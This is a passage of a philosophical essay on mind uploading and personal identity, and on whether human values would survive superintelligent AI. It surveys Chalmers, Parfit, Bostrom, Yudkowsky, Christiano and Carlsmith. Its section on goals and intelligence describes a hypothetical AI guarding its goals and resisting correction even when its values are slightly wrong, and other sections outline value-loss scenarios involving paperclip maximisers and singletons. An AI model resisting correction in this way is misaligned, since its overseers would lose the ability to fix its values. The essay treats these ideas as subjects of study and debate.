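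In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) argued that the essence of a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly." He called this position "Pattern Identity" and contrasted it with "Body Identity", the assumption that a person is the particular stuff of one human body. The philosopher Eric Olson describes the reasoning behind uploading more carefully. Your mental life today resembles yesterday's and results from it, and many people assume that this is all it takes to go on existing. An upload's mental life would resemble yours and result from it in much the same way.

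Moravec illustrated the idea with a story that he told in more than one version. In the 1989 version, you lie awake in an operating theatre, with no feeling in your skull. A robot surgeon places its hand, which is full of microscopic instruments, on your brain, measures the top few millimetres and writes a program that imitates them. While you press a button, the program's signals override those of the real tissue, so you can check whether you feel any difference. Once you are satisfied that you don't, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, sucks away the tissue that no longer does anything and moves its hand down to the next layer. Eventually your skull is empty, though you have never lost consciousness or even your train of thought. The surgeon lifts out its hand and your old body dies. After a moment of darkness, you open your eyes in a new body whose colour you chose.

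The button makes Moravec's story persuasive, but it is a weaker test than it looks. The program sends the rest of your brain the same signals the tissue would have sent, so you would report no difference whatever had happened to your experience. Moravec also tells the whole story in the second person. He calls the one who wakes in the new body "you", which a sceptic would dispute.

### Whether the upload would be conscious

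Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living tissue can have experiences, a view to which the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block are sympathetic. If this is right, a simulated brain has no experiences, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Functionalists, including Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. If they are right, a simulated brain can have experiences, just as a simulated computer really computes.

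Chalmers admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could produce consciousness. But nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference in principle that would favour neurons. His main argument imagines surgeons replacing a woman's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that she is conscious. Her consciousness must then do one of three things:

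- It vanishes suddenly. In that case one neuron, or some smaller part, makes the difference between a full inner life and none at all, which is very hard to believe.
- It fades. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the colours of a sunset. Her mind would be working as well as ever, yet she would be badly wrong about her own experience.
- It stays. Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible, and infers that the finished upload is conscious too.

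Chalmers's argument needs chips that imitate neurons perfectly, and no computer chip could do that if neurons do something that no computer can calculate. A biological theorist can also accept that the woman's experience would fade. The chips are designed to preserve her behaviour, including what she says, so she would praise the sunset whether or not she saw its colours. Chalmers has shown that the biological view has a very strange consequence, which is a good reason to doubt it, but he hasn't refuted it.

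He also predicts that the doubt will fade in practice, once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did. That seems likely, but people would be just as convinced if the relatives had lost their consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider, by contrast, told Nautilus that an upload would be neither conscious nor you, and that uploading would be "suicide".

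### One per cent a month

Chalmers argues that if the upload is conscious, as functionalists hold, it is also the same person. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, so that after 100 months the whole brain is silicon. Dave₀ is the original man, and Daveₙ is the person after *n* months.

1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
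2. If each of them is the same person as the one before, then Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀.
3. Therefore Dave₁₀₀, whose brain is entirely artificial, is Dave.

The logic of identity supports the second premise: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Anyone who denies the first premise must say that one of the monthly operations kills Dave. Chalmers can then divide that operation into smaller ones, until his opponent has to say that replacing a single neuron kills Dave. Neurons die in everyone's brain, and we don't think that losing one might kill us.

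Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies to Chalmers by imagining a brain gradually replaced with Lego. A man could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of about that size, but he couldn't survive having all of it replaced. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego bricks, do the work of the tissue they replace, but Weir thinks this helps Chalmers only if keeping the function keeps the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir is right that surviving the first operation doesn't guarantee surviving the ninetieth, when little of the original brain remains. However, the man with the Lego brain gets visibly worse, and doctors could say roughly when he died and why. Dave is as well in the ninetieth month as in the first, so anyone who thinks he has died must explain his death in some other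 way.

On one such account, Dave dies gradually. Dave₁ is almost wholly Dave, Dave₅₀ much less so, and Dave₁₀₀ hardly at all. Chalmers finds it odd that survival should come in degrees, and he worries that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would then also be killing us slowly.

Chalmers also argues that if Dave stays awake, a single stream of consciousness seems to run from the first operation to the last, and he considers this very strong evidence that one person lived through the whole procedure. Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi, whose objections Weir reports, think consciousness might be continuous in the sense that someone is conscious at every moment, without it being the same person throughout. If "continuous" already means that the person stays the same, Chalmers has assumed his conclusion. Corabi and Schneider also give no weight to his prediction that Dave's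 family would accept the upload as Dave, because a perfect impostor would convince them too.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over eight years, he should survive it over hours, minutes, seconds and, at the limit, all at once. This is the same reasoning by small steps that failed to show that Kurzweil's merged civilisation would stay human, and Chalmers is much less confident of it than of the slow version. Replacing a ship's planks one at a time preserves the ship in a way that building a duplicate from fresh timber does not. Similarly, Dave may survive gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages, which instant replacement lacks.

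### When the original is still alive

A second argument from Chalmers counts against survival. Suppose technicians scanned Dave yesterday without harming him and activated an upload, DigiDave. The man with Dave's body, BioDave, then went home. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy with rights of his own.

1. When the original survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
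2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, he is not Dave when the technicians destroy the original.
3. Therefore destructive uploading does not preserve Dave.

Kurzweil took this seriously too. He imagined waking one morning to hear that technicians had copied him into something more durable and no longer needed his old body, and said he "may beg to differ". In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, written for a conference on consciousness that year, Kurzweil (2002) wrote that the survival of the copy, "Ray 2", would not be immortality for him. In *Who am I?* he extended the puzzle to gradual replacement. If technicians copy him and destroy the original, he is gone. Gradual replacement has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, so it should also be the end of him. But his body is always replacing its own matter, so perhaps he is constantly being replaced by someone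 very like him. Kurzweil left the question open, which is more cautious than his talk of merging would suggest.

One solution is to say that Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, which is BioDave while BioDave lives and DigiDave otherwise. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to another body, even if nothing about DigiDave himself changes.

Moravec answers that BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave. He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which is still one message however many books contain it. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, which can have many instances as a book can have many copies. But an abstract object such as a novel cannot be hungry or frightened. And if someone hurts DigiDave, BioDave feels nothing, which is hard to explain if they are one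 person. Moravec allows that two copies become two people as their experiences diverge. He thinks that killing one immediately would be no loss, but that killing one a year later would be the murder of a unique human being. He doesn't know how much they must diverge first, and compares the problem to deciding when a fetus becomes a person.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. In the 2020 survey, which included a question about uploading itself, roughly twice as many respondents chose death as survival. Chalmers leans towards survival. He would hesitate to use any method that destroyed his brain in one go, but says he would be happy to upload gradually.

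### Parfit on what matters

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat BioDave and DigiDave as equally good survivors of Dave, even though neither is strictly identical to him. He takes this reply from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) greatly influenced the debate about personal identity.

Weir explains that Parfit thought being the same person consists only in the continuity of such things as memories, intentions and character, so that people are in this respect like nations. England after the Norman Conquest of 1066 continued the old kingdom in some ways and broke with it in others. Once historians have described all these continuities and breaks, nothing remains to discover about whether it was really the same country. Most people assume instead that identity is all or nothing, so that if surgeons replace half your brain with silicon tonight,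 either you or someone else will wake up tomorrow, even if nobody can tell which.

Parfit's main reason for thinking that identity does not matter comes from cases of branching. Suppose technicians load your mind into a computer, preserving everything your survival requires, and then load it into a second computer as well. The uploads are distinct, so they cannot both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you than the other. It seems to follow that neither is you, and that making the second upload ended your existence without changing the first. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that we should care about continuity, which both uploads have, rather than identity as such.

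If Parfit is right, a dying woman considering uploading needs to know only whether the upload will be conscious and have her memories, plans and character. Whether it will also be her should not matter to her. A second copy would not be a disaster, and a backup made last month would save most of what she has reason to want, as Moravec also believed. Parfit's view also applies to people who die too soon to upload. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might restore them from frozen brains, or rebuild them from writings, recordings and scans. If what matters is how much of a person's mind continues, nobody has to decide whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein himself or only a replica.

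Parfit's view makes death less terrible, and so makes escaping it less valuable. Weir thinks this is fatal to transhumanism in its usual form. Transhumanists call death a tragedy and promise that *you* will enjoy the posthuman future, which makes sense only if your own survival matters deeply. To show that technology can keep you alive, they say that you are only a pattern, but Weir thinks the survival of a pattern doesn't matter that deeply. If they adopt the all-or-nothing view instead, survival still matters deeply, but nobody can tell whether a person survives a given operation.

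The philosopher Ernest Sosa replies to Parfit that we can go on valuing something after learning what it consists of. A lover of cubes who learns that cubes are six-sided solids with square faces should start loving those solids. Weir thinks we are more like someone who prized amethyst, believing it magically prevented drunkenness, and then learned that it was ordinary purple quartz.

The right comparison depends on what a person wants from the future. A woman who wants to finish her novel and see her daughter grow up can have these things if her plans and affections continue. She misses out only if she also wanted a deeper kind of sameness, which Parfit thinks nobody has and which she would therefore have lacked before the upload too. Parfit thought that being destroyed and copied was about as good as ordinary survival, because ordinary survival is also only continuity. Weir's dilemma therefore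 counts against the hope of ordinary survival as much as against the hope of surviving as an upload. The pattern view is more convincing as an account of what is worth preserving than as proof that DigiDave is Dave.

### Schneider and Hayles

In Nautilus, Schneider calls the pattern view "patternism" and attributes it to both Kurzweil and Bostrom. One of her objections uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a gravely ill man has his mind copied into a durable new body. The copy is delighted, but the man discovers that he is still ill. Both have the pattern, but only one of them is the original man. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of her 2019 book *Artificial You* adds that Schneider finds patternism more realistic if it also requires people, like other physical things, to follow an unbroken path through space and time. A mind that travels to a computer as data does not follow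 such a path.

The best reply is to give up scanning and replace the neurons in place. If each chip goes exactly where its neuron was, the path stays continuous, and Dave's hundred-month replacement could be done this way. Schneider's objection then rules out Moravec's backups and his plan to send minds between planets by laser, but not gradual uploading.

Her other objection concerns enhancement. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she asked the science journalist John Horgan to imagine a shop in 2040 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells "Human Calculator" for mathematics and "Zen Garden" for meditation, and may soon offer "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is a pattern, enough changes to the pattern should end that person, and patternists need to say how many changes that takes. They can fairly reply that most boundaries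 are vague, and that childhood ends even though it has no exact last day. This defends the theory but doesn't tell a customer forty months into Merge whether to stop.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objects to Schneider and Moravec's shared assumption that the hard part is moving the mind. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) opens with Moravec's surgeon, and she recalls that Moravec's dream struck her as a nightmare. She charges him with treating the body as incidental, as if a mind could leave it and remain unchanged. She traces the mistake to the mid-twentieth century, when engineers such as Claude Shannon defined information without reference to what carried it. The definition was useful for designing telephone lines, but later thinkers applied it to people. Hayles, a leading figure in critical posthumanism, doesn't defend the humanist picture of the person either. In her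 view, Moravec keeps one of its worst features, the idea that a person is a mind that happens to own a body. The historian Michael Bess similarly argues in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body* that a mind without a human body and social life would not be recognisably human.

Uploaders can reply that they will upload the body as well. Moravec's own definition covers the process in the head *and body*, and Chalmers gives his upload artificial eyes, ears and limbs in a real or virtual environment. A thorough simulation could include a heartbeat, hormones and an empty stomach. Uploaders who make this reply answer anyone who thinks an upload must be bodiless, but they concede Hayles's main point, that the body helps to make the mind what it is. They also give up much of what Moravec looks forward to, such as thinking a thousand times faster, editing his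 own capacity for boredom and exploring a neutron star in a body built of neutron matter. Hayles's objection is stronger against these plans for life after uploading than against uploading itself.

### How much change a person can survive

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now living. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (healthy lifespan, thought or emotion) far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology. Someone still vigorous at 170 would qualify, even with an ordinary mind.

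A good posthuman life would not by itself benefit anyone alive today. Bostrom supposes that Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, and that Bloggs agrees. Turning Bloggs into Haydn would still do Bloggs no good if it erased his memories, goals and personality, because he would no longer exist to enjoy the music. Becoming posthuman is good for a person only if enough of that person comes through. Bostrom thinks the case for this is strongest when:

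- the change adds or improves capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it happens gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time;
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- she keeps many of her relationships;
- the change fits her own story of her life.

He doesn't insist on all seven and asks only that we judge enhancement no more strictly than emigration or religious conversion. He also compares enhancement to growing up, in reply to the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who had argued that nobody should want to live 200 years because the links of memory and intention that make someone a single person could not last that long. Bostrom answers that adults don't remember infancy and infants have no plans for middle age, yet we don't think growing up is bad for a child.

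Unlike an infant, who has very little to lose, an adult has promises, a marriage and convictions about how to live. A change that destroyed these could be a serious loss even if the result was splendid. Bostrom accepts part of this. If Bloggs cares most about his commitment to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her central wishes is that he not become posthuman, then becoming posthuman could be bad for him.

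How much change Bostrom's condition allows depends on whether a person must keep direct links to her earlier self or only an unbroken chain of links. Suppose a woman keeps 90 per cent of her character and memories each decade and replaces the rest. After a century she has about 35 per cent of what she started with, and after five centuries about half of one per cent. If an unbroken chain is enough, she is still the same person, and she could change without limit if she did so slowly. Chalmers takes roughly this view of gradual enhancement. If she needs direct links, she ceased to exist at some point. Most of Bostrom's list concerns direct links, although he adds that it can be better to live on and develop than to die, even when the links grow weak.

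The standard of direct links easily allows a much longer healthy life, a better memory and a finer ear. Moravec's thousandfold speed is harder to allow, because a one-minute chat with an unenhanced friend would seem to last almost 17 hours. Most friendships would end unless the friends sped up too or the faster person slowed down to meet them. His last stage fails the standard altogether. People pass through the singularity as individuals, but he expects their uploaded minds to trade memories so freely afterwards that in the long run each will "remember mostly other people's experiences", until life, death and identity lose their present meaning.

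Molly does better at first, because losing her biological brain need not matter if the rest of her mind has taken over its work. But her childhood memories are now a tiny part of that mind. If her old desires still help decide what she does, it is reasonable to say that she survived. If the new parts decide everything and keep her childhood only as a record, she has been replaced, as Bloggs is when he becomes Haydn, even if Haydn keeps Bloggs's diary.

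## Whether human values could survive without humans

Humanity might outlast the singularity through its values, much as a hospital can do the good its founder wanted after she dies, even if she never saw it open. If no upload is ever the same person as the human who was uploaded, the minds of the year 3000 could still love their friends and hate cruelty. On this humanist view, what people care about has to survive, even if no human beings are left to care about it.

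Many who hold this view argue from the orthogonality thesis that a mind far cleverer than ours would not necessarily avoid cruelty or endless repetition. An optimist might expect such a mind to avoid both because they look stupid, and so expect these values to survive without deliberate effort.

### Goals and intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis as a claim about possible minds, that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, which turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips.

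Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is narrower than reason in the full sense. Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never minds a pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a brilliant planner who, for example, schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must obey them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

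The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Bostrom doesn't depend on Hume, though, because even if moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire can outweigh them. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher points out that this reply relies on final goals that are both overwhelming and stable. Somebody could build a machine with such goals, but one with weaker and more changeable goals might be open to moral argument, as people sometimes are.

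Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends the narrower thesis that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. The philosopher Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis altogether. Neither Bostrom's version nor Armstrong's is a claim about which goals are likely. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a simple goal would be easier to build than a humanlike set of values, which was reasonable if programmers had to write the goals out by hand. Today's language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, though they need not share those values. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a highly intelligent mind might leave no music or friendship in the world, so its makers have to find a way to give it values that include them.

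A machine that had our values would probably keep them. An agent is more likely to reach its goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to protect them from change. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. He also observes that people often let their own values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. It would be very good to have a superintelligence that protected the right values, but it would resist correction just as firmly if its values were slightly wrong.

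### Everything except boredom

Yudkowsky thinks that nearly right could be worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay of 2009, he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. He presents the claim as the conclusion of several years of blogging and only sketches the argument, which goes roughly like this:

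1. Human values are many, and no one of them contains the rest.
2. They exist in human brains because of how humans happened to evolve. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, and in our case it did so by producing creatures that want love and novelty for their own sake. A mind with a different origin need not want either.
3. A superintelligence arranges the world to suit its goals and gives no weight to anything they leave out.
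4. Some omissions ruin everything, even if every other human value is in place.
5. After such an omission, no agent with the power to fix it wants the missing value back.
6. Therefore a future without detailed inheritance will very probably be worthless.

Yudkowsky supports the surprising fourth step by imagining a mind that has every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, throughout all the space it can reach.

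A made-up example shows why such a small difference matters so much. Suppose the best concert ever given is worth half as much to a listener each time she hears it again. A thousand performances are then worth just under twice as much as the first, and so are a trillion, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never reaches 2. The mind without boredom values every performance as much as the first, so it has no reason to stage anything else. It agrees with her about the first concert, but she would consider nearly everything it makes afterwards a waste.

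Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about. It would keep feeling that it had met the perfect lover or made a great discovery when it had done neither. Another mind might have all our values except the one we place on conscious experience, and make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He isn't sure this second mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

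Critics of the boredom example say that any clever agent would get bored, because an agent that never tries anything new misses better options, so curiosity should appear in every successful mind. Yudkowsky replies in *In Praise of Boredom* that exploring helps an agent only while there is something useful left to learn. A diner who wants only the best food, and has 10,000 dinners ahead of him in a town with fifty restaurants, should try each one a few times, then eat at the best one for the rest of his life. Most people would hate that, because they want regular novelty for its own sake. The critics can answer that rivals keep changing the world, so there is always more to learn. That would give a mind a reason to keep studying its rivals, but not necessarily to enjoy a new song.

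Another objection is that the argument is provincial. People who raise it imagine a galaxy full of strange beings who want nothing we want but find great interest in their own lives, and they would be happy to leave the future to such beings. Yudkowsky would be happy too, and says this is what the future looks like if things go *well*. But he thinks these people have assumed, without noticing, that the beings feel, learn and choose, which are things humans value. A paperclip maximiser does not value a "wonderful and mysterious universe" and will not produce one by accident.

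This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all minds are equally welcome, but it is weaker as a forecast because its examples remove a value completely. A machine that learned from billions of human sentences might instead end up with an imprecise copy of every value, including boredom. How useful that copy is depends on how strongly the machine optimizes. A slight misjudgement about novelty does little harm if the machine only runs hospitals and railways, but a machine that rebuilds whole galaxies to get the highest possible score will exploit any error in the copy.

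### Extrapolating what people want

Even if the inheritance must be so detailed, passing on today's values exactly as they are could preserve their mistakes; people in 1800, for example, would have passed on slavery. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to let the values grow. He introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is in box B, so although Fred's decision is box A, his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B.

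Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to work out the volition of the human species. It would predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. The clause about the people we wished we were covers cases like Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him, but an AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at his plan if the hatred faded. The AI therefore concludes that Fred's volition is for Steve to live. It extrapolates people together because they change their minds by talking to one another, which a forecast of each person in isolation would leave out.

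Forecasts of what people will wish for become less trustworthy the further ahead they reach. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a future wish is, "muddle" for how far a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. He suggests that distant wishes should have more power to forbid than to command. An 80 per cent chance that our remote descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. If the wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

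He designed all this as a starting point. The AI would first use humanity's volition to work out what program humanity wants to run, which might be quite different from his design, or might not involve a superintelligence at all. He proposes this instead of a short list of moral principles because people have hundreds of drives, and an AI that inherited only ten of them would override the rest, perhaps by keeping everyone safe at the expense of their liberty.

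The proposal seems circular, because the AI has to know what counts as growing wiser before it can work out what wiser people would want. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by starting with simpler changes, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and letting the people changed in these ways define wisdom. But people's values may depend on the order in which they learn facts and who teaches them. If one friend sent Fred to a library and another sent him to a church, he might come back from each with different values. Yudkowsky grants that different starting definitions might lead to different outcomes, and he accepts this as long as each outcome is good to live in, but someone who thinks ethics has one right answer will strongly object.

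### A busy world with nobody in it

All this assumes a single superintelligence with no competitors. Bostrom's 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" describes how values could vanish when many minds compete, even if all of them start out human. It disputes the comforting belief that evolution leads towards higher and more worthwhile forms of life, offering two scenarios in which life grows ever more complex and intelligent while everything we care about disappears.

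In one scenario, uploads begin to outsource parts of their thinking. They can rent specialist modules that handle arithmetic, language and planning better than they do. Some uploads prefer to keep their whole minds, but they work less efficiently and are outcompeted. Eventually, optimised modules trade with one another and no complete mind is left. If the modules are not conscious, nobody is there to enjoy the dazzling economy they produce, an outcome Bostrom called a Disneyland without children in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

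In the other story, the workers stay conscious but do nothing but work. Humans joke, dance and play partly because these advertise a quick mind or a healthy body to mates and allies. An upload's customers could test its abilities directly, so they would not need these displays. Bostrom suspects that unbroken drudgery might then be the fittest way of life.

Small differences in growth rate can cause this. Suppose one group of uploads reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a little on music and friends and grows by 9 per cent. If they start out equal, the first group is about 96 times as large after five centuries and more than 9,000 times as large after ten. The second group has grown too, so it is not extinct, but its members' freedom to live as they like depends on whether the majority respects their property. They could also save first and enjoy themselves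 later, but by then their habits may have changed.

The drudgery might not be miserable. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom warns against judging such work by how *we* would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families again. An employer who could copy any worker would probably copy people who love the job. A world of contented workers is much better than a world of suffering ones, though it still lacks most of what is on Yudkowsky's list of drives. Workers might also lose their pleasure in the job, since selection would favour any who did it a little faster without that pleasure.

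Bostrom concludes that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing the rules so that competition rewards different kinds of life. The policy would require a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a world government or a superintelligence. A body that could decide what every mind may become would have enormous power, and people who relied on it to escape competition would have to trust it.

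### When another mind's success is good news

Most AI researchers hope to preserve human values by building "aligned" AI, meaning AI that tries to do what people want it to do. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked when we should still be glad, if alignment fails, that the resulting AI flourishes on its own terms. He guessed that this possibility recovers about 25 per cent of the expected value we would otherwise lose to unaligned AI, and said that more thought might change the figure to zero or to above 90 per cent.

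An average of a quarter could mean that every unaligned AI is worth a quarter as much as an aligned one, or that one in four is worth as much and the others are worth nothing. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, a good successor must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as an aligned AI. No unaligned AI would meet that standard if each were worth a quarter, but if one in four did, it would be very important to know which. In 2018 Christiano thought that which AIs are good successors might be the most important question in moral philosophy.

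Paul Christiano disagrees with the common feeling that we should be pleased for our AI descendants whatever they choose. He thinks it comes from picturing them as children, when they might be more like companies. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the galaxy pursuing something like profit would be a descendant too, and it isn't obvious that its success would be worth anything. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett replies that people often give unaligned AI a low value because they have a stereotype in mind, the paperclip maximiser. Barnett is right that this is an extreme case, but PepsiCo is a fairer example and raises the same doubt.

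Christiano's example of a promising successor is deliberately far-fetched. Suppose we simulate the history of the Earth, restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its people the real world and hand it over to them. They would have evolved in families and societies as we did, so they might care about things we recognise. They would also be safer than we are because they would already live in computers, where no ecological disaster could harm them and they could think as fast as any AI they built.

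His argument from cooperation starts with the possibility that we might be the ones in the simulation. If we were, we would hope that the people running it were generous. Suppose many civilisations are at our stage, too far apart ever to communicate. On its own, each has a 50 per cent chance of losing its universe to a worthless machine. If each instead handed its universe to another civilisation of the same cooperative kind, and 90 per cent of those came through safely, each set of values would govern 0.9 of a universe on average, up from 0.5. (The figures are again invented.) Every civilisation gains, even if it cares nothing about the strangers it lets in, because some other civilisation lets in people like its own.

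The civilisations exchange no messages or payments, so one could keep its own universe and still hope to benefit from others' generosity. Christiano's reply relies on a disputed idea in decision theory, that an agent should treat its choice as settling what all sufficiently similar agents choose. A civilisation that defected would then have to expect the others to defect too. The arrangement also works only if each civilisation hands its universe to partners who would do the same. It cannot find out simply by simulating them, because they might be running simulations of their own. One critic thought that predicting them could be as difficult as aligning an AI. Christiano thought it would be easier, since anyone able to rerun evolution could observe them under thousands of different conditions. That doesn't make the plan humane, because each rerun might contain billions of people who suffer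 and die.

Several readers objected that any successor we would be glad of would have to share our values. That is partly true of the simulated civilisation, whose people would probably love their children. But the cooperation argument requires only a shared willingness to treat strangers fairly, not shared tastes. If that argument works, the golden rule may be the part of human morality that most needs to survive. It is also disputed whether an AI that shares none of our values could still have moral worth.

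### Carlsmith on trust and control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Yudkowsky's fears seriously but is uneasy about where they lead. His 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work) examines what he calls deep atheism, a refusal to trust that either nature or bare intelligence will be good. He asks why a deep atheist should trust other humans. If extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless future, and any two people have slightly different values, then a future optimised by someone else should be nearly worthless to you. By the same reasoning, so would a future optimised by your great-grandchildren, and so might one optimised by you in forty years.

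Yudkowsky's scheme depends on something like the idea that human disagreements would shrink if people knew more and thought longer, because they share a brain design. But some people's views become stranger as they reflect. Some philosophers conclude, after a lifetime of careful thought, that pleasure is the only good and that a repeated pleasure is worth as much as a new one. Given a galaxy, such a philosopher might fill it with identical moments of bliss. Ordinary human argument would then have led to a result very close to that of the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes.

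A more promising reply is that people wouldn't optimise so hard. Most people don't want every atom arranged to suit them, and those who disagree can share. One per cent of the Milky Way contains about a billion stars, which is plenty for any way of life that doesn't need to fill everything. But this reply also makes some machines less frightening, because an AI with odd tastes and modest wants that kept its agreements would leave room for everyone else. The fragility argument is then strongest against minds that are both alien and insatiable, and it gives much less reason to fear future humans unless one of them gets all the power.

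Carlsmith also worries that this kind of distrust licenses too much control. If your values are the only protection against a worthless universe, you have a reason to control the values of everyone who comes after you. He discusses C. S. Lewis's warning in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) about a generation, the Conditioners, with the power to shape all later people as they pleased. Because they no longer believed in objective morality, they would follow only their own impulses. Lewis held that cultures everywhere had recognised much the same moral law, and that values could not be grounded in mere instinct. Carlsmith doesn't accept that people who reject objective morality must become tyrants. Such people can think that values come from human nature and still value other people's freedom, and can tell teaching from brainwashing.

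Carlsmith also thinks that people already have good ways to treat those whose values differ from theirs. They respect boundaries, tolerate what they dislike and make fair bargains. The police shouldn't seize a man's garage because he fills it with paperclips, for example, but they should stop him from melting down his neighbours' cars. He would like us to treat AI the same way where we can. But he recognises that a powerful stranger may not return gentle treatment, and recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaska's grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one killed him.

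The man with the garage had his tastes before the police arrived, whereas an AI company chooses what its machines will want. The company can't make that choice just by respecting existing boundaries. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating them. A company that makes a conscious machine love its work has perhaps avoided endangering humanity by mistreating the machine.

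### Whose values, and for how long

Any plan for carrying human values forward has to decide whose values to include. Yudkowsky includes those of everyone alive, and defends this choice by imagining terrorists who are building a superintelligence and fear making a mistake. He would never advise them to enact their own values, nor would they advise him to enact his. The most that either could sensibly ask of the other is to consult all of humanity, so he concludes that he should do that himself.

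Consulting everyone may go badly. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would turn out kind when extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone do as they like with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, since this would harm none of the voters. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the first program, because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would let the programmers stop the program but not direct it. His modesty about his own judgement is admirable, but it leaves the beings who most need protection without a vote. Chimpanzees would also have no vote unless the human majority decided to extend citizenship to them.

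The values that prevail will change over time. Yudkowsky thinks that something about even the best future "will horrify us", just as the year 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. He suggests that most abolitionists of that time would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether freeing the slaves was wise if it led to that. If people in the past could have vetoed later changes in values, they would have blocked real progress. The economist Robin Hanson expects our descendants' values to drift far from ours whether or not those descendants are machines.

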